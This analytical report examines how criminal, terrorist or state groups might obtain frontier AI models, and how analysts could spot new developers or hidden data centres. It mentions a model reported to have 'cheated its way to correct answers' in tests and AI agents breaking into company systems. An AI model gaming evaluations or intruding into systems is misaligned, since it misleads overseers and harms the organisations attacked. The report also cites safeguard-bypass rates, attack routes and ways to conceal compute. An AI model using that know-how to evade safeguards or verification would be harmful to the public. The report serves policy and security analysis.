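Appropriation means obtaining AI research or models that other people made, whether lawfully or unlawfully. A criminal or terrorist group could download an open-weight model, misuse a paid account, use stolen computing services, steal weights or methods, recruit an insider, or get help from a state. The group's gains depend on the route, and most routes leave it without the staff and chips to build anything newer.

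### Downloading, renting and using stolen computers

The easiest way for these groups to obtain others' research is to download it. In August 2026 Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At one byte per parameter, the weights fit on a single server with eight H100s, which costs about $140,000 a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour. The alleged leader of the LockBit gang could have rented more than 150 of these servers with his $22 million a year.

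A group that downloads an open-weight model gets a permanent copy that nobody can monitor or withdraw. But the group has to wait for someone else to publish a better model, and the copy can't yet be relied on for expert-level work. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios and refused none.

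A paid account can give access to a stronger model, but only until the provider closes the account. In 2025, state-sponsored Chinese hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the following ten days.

Criminals also steal computing services. Microsoft, for example, sued a network that resold stolen access to its AI. Stolen computing can be enough to run a model, but it is a poor way to train one. DeepSeek's technical report puts the training of V3 at about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A group using 1,000 stolen H800s would need them for 116 days, while the owner lost $48,000 worth of computing a day. The owner would be much more likely to overlook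 someone using eight chips for one evening to run a model.

### RAND's classes of attacker

The standard reference on the theft of closed models is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop most attackers in the matching class and the classes below it.

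| Class | Attacker | Rough upper limit for one operation | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
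| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a study co-written by the company's chief executive. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and estimates how feasible each is for each class of attacker.

Organised crime therefore falls in the middle, below leading states. Those states have specialists whose knowledge is ahead of anything public, network access built up over years, and no fear of their own police. Money alone doesn't explain the gap, since LockBit's alleged leader made $1 million in less than three weeks. Terrorist groups have no class of their own, and most would probably belong in the first or second.

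AI may be weakening the link between a group's size and the class of operation it can attempt. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If AI agents can replace several of the ten people in a class 3 operation, a smaller gang could attempt one.

Outsiders can't tell which of RAND's security levels the leading laboratories have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the companies don't state their level publicly. Instead, they describe the attackers they have in mind. In a statement of October 2026, quoted in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), OpenAI lists insiders, cybercriminals and nation states, but doesn't say how well its defences would work against each. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework does use RAND's levels, but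 as recommendations for models with particular capabilities.

SL5 is still largely a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set out detailed requirements for it.

The methods used to build a model are harder to protect than its weights. A company can keep weights in a few guarded places, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that knowledge of methods is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A thief might learn something important from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. That knowledge is valuable to a state or a rival company with its own training programme, but a gang without one could do little with it except sell it.

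### What thieves and intruders have taken

Four incidents show how far individuals and small groups have got.

| Incident | Who did it | What they obtained | What they did not obtain, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, an employee | Over 2,000 pages on chips, data centres and software | Model weights |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | A hacker, apparently acting alone | Design details from an internal forum | Access to the systems that hold and build its AI |
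| OpenAI, September 2026 | An engineer, according to prosecutors | Possibly recordings of meetings | Weights, source code or customer data |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | The security start-up Cathedral | Internal messages, pay data and some customer contacts | Weights or source code |

Ding's case is the best documented. He took designs for Google's TPU chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, proposed to copy and improve Google's ten-thousand-chip platform. The documents could have helped Zhisuan connect ten thousand chips, but the company would still have had to buy the chips.

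A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September he received a prison sentence one day short of a year. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The case is much stronger evidence of commercial theft than of a state operation.

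The case against the OpenAI engineer is still open. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a conference room on 30 September, and the FBI arrested him the following week. He is charged with trying to intercept conversations, but the complaint doesn't state his purpose. If the charge is true, he was seeking the kind of spoken knowledge that RAND considers hardest to contain.

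Cathedral's researchers took part in a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that they tried for several days without success, and then their AI agents got in within 12 hours through other companies' business software. Anthropic says it noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day. Access to sales and personnel systems falls far short of access to the weights, but internal messages can contain research ideas, and a criminal gang could use similar agents.

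None of these incidents involved a terrorist group, and nobody has publicly linked any of them to organised crime. But the public record may well be incomplete. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 theft but not the public or the FBI. The theft became public more than a year later. A company might also never notice a skilled theft.

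The closest publicly known case to a theft of model weights is the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta offered the model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted its weights on the open internet. Anyone with permission to hold a copy could pass it on, so no outsider needed to break in.

### Why stolen weights are not a research programme

Someone who stole a model's weights would not get the training data, the records of failed experiments or the staff needed to build a successor. The thief might also need to write new software to run the model, because laboratories tailor their software to their chips.

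Running thousands of agents for research would take a data centre. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. A criminal group would therefore have to hide what it was running from the company that owned the machines.

The stolen copy would also lose its advantage as open-weight models improved. If those models match its cyber skills after six or seven months, a thief who needs two months to get it working has four or five months before other criminals can download something as good. An unreleased model would stay ahead for longer.

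The obvious way for a ransomware gang to use stolen weights is extortion: it could demand money from the laboratory and threaten to publish them. Paying would be a poor bargain, since the laboratory could never be sure that the gang had deleted every copy. If the gang published the weights, a frontier model would become open-weight without the usual delay.

### How soon open models catch up on cyberattacks

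That delay is short even without theft. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The comparison used a version of Epoch AI's capability index that covers only cyber skills.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a slightly shorter lag for an earlier model, GLM-5.2. On the 70 short tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

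The lag may have grown again after July, or the two organisations' tests may differ. AISI's comparison didn't show whether open models could match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model that does well there might fail against a well-guarded company.

A single test can understate the gap between Chinese models and the strongest closed American ones. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But its developer, Z.ai, had specifically trained it to find flaws. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

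Even so, most groups have no need to steal, because the lag is only about half a year. A gang that can't break into Anthropic can wait for a similar model to be released for free. Using these models is also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

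### Groups that states direct or shelter

State protection can remove some of the obstacles that keep criminals in RAND's third class. Some states merely tolerate gangs that attack foreigners, while others also give them work. In 2019, for example, the US Treasury said that the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime gang, had worked for Russia's security service, the FSB.

In North Korea the hackers themselves work for the state. The FBI blames a North Korean operation called TraderTraitor for stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, though North Korea denies responsibility. Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) describes the operation as a state-sponsored unit that originated under the country's spy agency.

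The tracing firm TRM Labs estimates that North Korea stole $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2026 and $12.8 billion since 2017, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026). That leaves $5.4 billion for the years through 2025. Chainalysis, another tracing firm, estimates $6.75 billion through 2025, as PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026) reports. The two estimates differ by about a quarter, but TRM's figure for 2026 alone is higher than both, which makes 2026 by far the worst year.

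North Korea can't spend all of this. According to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026), the US government and private companies have frozen more than $2.7 billion of the Binance money. That would leave at most $4.7 billion of the 2026 total, before laundering costs. This could support a company like Z.ai for 12 to 16 years at $300 million to $400 million a year, or cover about five weeks of OpenAI's 2026 computing bill.

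North Korea therefore no longer lacks the money to become a follower, but it would still need thousands of advanced chips, which sanctions make hard to get, and enough experienced researchers. US officials say the stolen money supports the regime and its weapons programme, and there is no public evidence that any of it has paid for training a large model.

North Korea could also obtain research methods. The US Justice Department has brought cases over North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs at companies under false identities. They mostly do this to earn money, but the jobs could also give them access to research. Chainalysis reports that North Koreans have posed as investors to learn about the systems of AI and cryptocurrency companies. A state that already runs such schemes could make much better use of stolen methods than an ordinary gang.

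A state could also give or sell a model to a group it supports. No such transfer of a frontier model is publicly known, and states have good reasons to avoid one. The state couldn't take the copy back, the group might resell it or use it against the state, and investigators might trace it to the state. A state that wanted a deniable attack could run the model itself and share only the results. A government that was collapsing, or that shared an apocalyptic group's aims, might be less careful.

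### The dispute over open release

The debate over publishing model weights is mostly about whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patients' data to an outside company, and nobody can withdraw the model later, the way the US government withdrew Fable 5. They also let independent researchers examine a model directly. AISI, which worries about misuse, relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

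Defenders can use the models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer programmers need strong tools as much as the few organisations with access to Mythos do, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters.

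The main objection is that publication is irreversible. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can repair it, close accounts or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot do any of this to their copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, later found that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested.

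Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's report that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can respond.

Events since GLM-5.3's release partly test these arguments. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that even an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster, since little seemed to have changed a month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of serious software flaws, called "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. The Binance theft doesn't settle the matter, because the exchange hasn't published how it happened and no public evidence links it to an open model.

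For cyberattacks, delaying a model's open release after its closed release seems more useful than banning open release. Trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became widely available. Such a delay helps much less if organisations are slow to install the repairs, and most need far more than two weeks. It also does little against dangers that no software update can fix, such as help with biological weapons, so the case for withholding model weights is much stronger there.

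### Ranking the routes

The routes that criminal and terrorist groups are most likely to use are mostly not the most harmful. The ranks below are judgements about these groups, with 1 as the most likely or most serious. Insiders could be involved in either kind of theft, but they could take methods more easily.

| Route | Likelihood | Consequence of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | 1 | 3 |
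| Misuse of paid access | 2 | 5 |
| Stolen computing services | 3 | 6 |
| Theft of methods, often by insiders | 4 | 4 |
| Theft of frontier weights | 5 | 2 |
| Purchase or transfer from a state | 6 | 1 |

Criminals already use the top three routes. A transfer from a state ranks first by consequence because the state could also provide chips, trained staff and a safe place to work, and together these might turn a group that only holds others' research into a follower in the race. Theft of weights ranks second because it could give an unreleased model to people who would remove its safeguards, and publishing the weights would spread the model to everyone else. Stolen methods would matter more if the buyer were a state.

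Open release deserves the most attention when predicting what criminal and terrorist groups will have next year. It is the only route near the top of both lists, and a group needs neither skill nor luck to use it.

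## Keeping the list of entrants up to date

xAI went from its founding to the frontier in 28 months. That is less than the gap between the two surveys in which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to find every AGI project in the world. An entrant's whole rise could fit between two such counts.

### How the surveys counted projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's first count, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), found 45 projects in 30 countries. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

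Both surveys used only public information, such as earlier reviews, the field's journal and conference papers, and web searches. The second added Crunchbase (a company database), GitHub (where programmers share code), and suggestions from readers. The researchers counted a project as active if it had shown any sign of activity in the previous three years. They then recorded seven attributes for each project: type of institution, open-source code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size.

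Most of the increase from 45 projects to 72 came from wider searching. Of the 39 projects new to the second survey, 26 turned up only through the added search methods. When Fitzgerald and colleagues recounted 2017, they found at least 70 projects, so the real increase over three years was about two.

Private companies hosted at least part of 39 projects in 2020, and academic institutions 15. Nine projects had military connections, mostly grants for basic research. The survey found no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but it did not look for secret programmes. Thirty projects had about five full-time staff or fewer. Only four were large, with roughly 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

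Fitzgerald and colleagues also estimated how many projects their survey had missed. Six projects that existed in 2017 became visible only later, so they suggested that about six more might be hidden in 2020. That estimate is probably too low, because it is based only on projects that surfaced within three years.

### The 2020 list, seen from 2026

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 2020 survey listed OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, but it predates Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which all began in 2023. It also listed groups at Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent, companies that are now behind the leaders. The survey found no large government project, and none is publicly known today.

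The more instructive omissions by Fitzgerald and colleagues were organizations that already existed in 2020. They looked carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba and Amazon but found none. They excluded Google Brain because it focused on narrow AI, although its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, owned about 1,000 AI chips by 2019 but announced no AGI project until 2023.

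The survey missed them because it left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless they said they wanted to build AGI. There were too many such groups to examine individually, and researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. The rule was reasonable at the time, but all the current leaders reached their position through deep learning.

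Relying on declared aims can also put projects on the list that don't belong there. The survey found another 39 projects that claimed an interest in AGI but showed little or no work on it. Some of them may have used the term to attract attention. Stated motives are no more reliable, since only 3 of the 45 projects at for-profit companies gave profit as a goal.

Staff counts were also misleading. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, and neither it nor Blue Brain produced a leading AI model. An analyst would probably have learned more about who was ahead by counting chips.

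### Signs that come before a model

An analyst who waits for a declaration or a finished model will usually identify a new entrant late, because other evidence appears earlier. The notice periods below run from the first visible sign to a competitive model, and are rough judgements based on a few cases.

| Sign | Notice | Who can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Power contracts | Two years or more | States, and companies that generate their own power or buy through a shell company |
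| Chip orders | One to three years | Smugglers, and developers that rent |
| Satellite images of construction | Up to two years | Developers that rent or use small sites |
| Funding | One to three years | States, and owners who pay from an existing business |
| Senior hires | One to two years | States, and entrants that train new graduates |
| Model releases | None | Anyone who keeps a model private |

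Chip orders would have given the earliest warning of DeepSeek, since High-Flyer bought its large cluster in 2021, more than three years before V3 came out. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, so it is little help in spotting a developer that rents them. It also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). If the central estimate is right, these and the million or so that Chinese companies owned legally would give China almost as much computing capacity as OpenAI used.

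Data center construction is harder to disguise. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because companies' publications are incomplete. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that its tracking misses many sites under 100 megawatts, and that a site's user is sometimes secret. The chips that trained Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 would probably fit in a site under 100 megawatts.

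Hiring can reveal an entrant before it has built anything. Microsoft hired Inflection's team in 2024 and released its first large in-house model in August 2025. Someone tracking hires would have missed DeepSeek, because it relied on recent graduates. Tracking funding would not have helped either, since the company took no outside money until 2026.

Model releases are the best evidence of what an entrant can do, but they come too late to serve as a warning. For example, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before selected outsiders got access.

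Most companies that show any one of these signs won't be entering the race. If 1 in 100 companies on a watch list is preparing to build a large model, and a sign appears in 80 percent of those companies and 10 percent of the others, a company that shows the sign has only a 7 percent chance of being an entrant. A second, independent sign of the same quality raises the chance to 39 percent, and a third to 84 percent. In practice signs overlap, since a company that raises money will usually hire people too, so each extra sign raises the chance by less than this. It still makes sense to look for a different kind of evidence before adding a name to the list.

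### What the law makes visible

Some developers now have to reveal themselves. The thresholds are as follows:

| Law | Who is covered | What becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Reports on released models, safety frameworks and, to the state, serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Registration, safety frameworks and incident reports |
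| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosures, with independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Models offered in the EU, with stricter duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission, and a public list of models in the stricter class |

New York's register will be close to an official list of large developers. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that registration had opened. EU notifications could provide earlier warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 training operations or learning that it will, which could be before training ends. California requires its largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, though the public doesn't see these.

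The thresholds leave large gaps. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only a third of the operations needed to reach the European threshold and a thirtieth of those needed to reach the Californian one. The first stage of training for MAI-Base-2 passed the European threshold but not the Californian one. The European Commission can place a model below its threshold in the stricter class, but it has to notice the model first.

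The revenue tests exempt companies that still depend on investors' money. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) sells nothing, so it would avoid the duties for large developers even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations. California would still require a report when SSI released the model.

Fixed thresholds also miss more developers as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, far below California's threshold and barely above the EU's. A government's secret military project would stay hidden under all of these laws, because the EU leaves national security to its member states and the American laws apply to private developers.

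### Hiding a data centre

A state that wanted to build AGI in secret would have to hide its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection. Satellites can usually identify one above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, by its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs large chillers or cooling towers on a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower.

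At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the upper end would be difficult. They give sizes, not probabilities of detection. Intelligence agencies may do better than the single open-source classifier behind the 10-megawatt figure, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

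A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run as large as Grok 3's in about 100 days. A state with such a site would be a serious follower, but the site would have only 6 percent of the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Entrants can also be hard to detect by their power use, because a state might not need the public grid. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could produce this much. They also see a role for spies, leaks and whistleblowers, which don't depend on the size of the building.

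A state could put an AI data center under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for 100,000 H100-equivalents, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. The best time to catch such a project would be during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels and outsiders can track the ships that lay power cables.

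### Spreading the chips or borrowing a company

A state could instead divide 100,000 H100-equivalents among 100 ordinary-looking buildings, but it would lose efficiency. By extrapolation from Epoch AI's figures for training over the internet, 100 sites would need about 2.4 times as much computation as one, so they would do the work of roughly 41,000 H100-equivalents in a single place. A state with private fibre-optic lines might lose less.

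More sites also mean more guards, technicians and deliveries. A project spread across many buildings may not be hard to find, even if each building is. As an illustration, if each of the 100 sites had an independent 2 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one came to light would be 87 percent.

A secret project inside an existing company can use data centres that are already built, and outsiders often don't know who uses them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several reasons such a project might be hard to keep secret: the developer may need customers to improve its models, foreign spies would probably find out, and more employees could leak as the work grew. The first reason looks weaker now that leading companies use new models internally for weeks or months. The other two still apply, so people are more likely than satellite images to reveal the project.

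The most explicit estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A passage quoted under *Additional research for Plan A* considers a Chinese project that starts diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States. It estimates that China could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 percent range) without leaving unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

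Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the same project's matching estimate that investigators could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both estimates assume that governments cooperate or enforce the deal competently. Without a deal, nobody would have the right to inspect anything, and a state could probably hide more. The project's staff disagreed about the modelling and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

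A secret project could therefore plausibly follow the leaders, but to lead the race it would need far more chips than these estimates allow, unless it worked inside a company that already had them.

### Five candidates scored

The table scores five candidates on whether each could build its own frontier model by the end of 2028, where 0 means clearly not, 1 doubtful, 2 likely and 3 clearly yes. The scores are judgements, and a candidate's lowest score matters more than its total, because money can't make up for having no reason to enter.

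| Candidate | Can it meet the cost? | Does it have a reason? | Is a route open? | Would it arrive in time? | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (platform) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| US government (state) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SSI (venture-funded) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Xiaomi (side entrant) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Black Axe (criminal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Microsoft already trains its own models, using a tiny fraction of its budget. It wants to depend less on OpenAI, but its long-term licence to OpenAI's models makes it less urgent for Microsoft to take the lead itself. It is probably months behind the leading developers.

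The US government could pay for a project or take over a company, though it would probably lose staff. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project could bring forward the growth of training compute by two years. Private companies have expanded a lot since then, so the gain might now be smaller. The government scores low on motive because it can already control who uses the best models.

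SSI exists to build superintelligence, but the $8 billion it has raised is less than a single leading training run might cost two years from now. Nobody outside the company can judge its method. FutureSearch gives it about a 10 percent chance of having a frontier model by mid-2028.

Xiaomi had the best open-weight model in October 2026, which shows that its approach works, but that model was well short of the top five. A cheap model for its own devices is worth more to the company than an expensive one that leads the field. Its main business could also fund a model that trails the leaders much more easily than it could fund a $12 billion training run.

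Black Axe may take in billions of euros a year, but the money comes from many small operations. It has no use for a frontier model that would justify the cost, cannot openly hire the staff, and has no known training programme. It could still download an open-weight model today, which would make it a holder.

The evidence below would change the scores:

| Candidate | Cost | Reason | Route | Time |
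|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Down: deep cuts in capital spending | Up: OpenAI withholds its best models | Down: the Superintelligence team leaves | Up: a top-five place on an independent index |
| US government | Down: Congress refuses the money | Up: theft of a leader's weights, or a collapse in private investment | Up: an order sending chips to a federal laboratory | Down: mass resignations after a takeover |
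| SSI | Up: a funded contract for a gigawatt | Down: a move into ordinary products | Up: outsiders reproduce its method | Up: independent tests of a strong model |
| Xiaomi | Up: an order for 100,000 advanced chips | Up: research spending far beyond what its devices need | Down: loss of key staff or chip supplies | Up: a top-five model |
| Black Axe | Up: one leader controls most of the money | Up: a profitable use that free models can't serve | Up: a state provides shelter and staff | Up: police find a large training cluster |

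Evidence about a candidate's lowest score deserves attention first. Another $50 billion for the US government's science programmes would barely change its place on the list, but the theft of a leading company's model weights could turn the government from a regulator into a builder within months.
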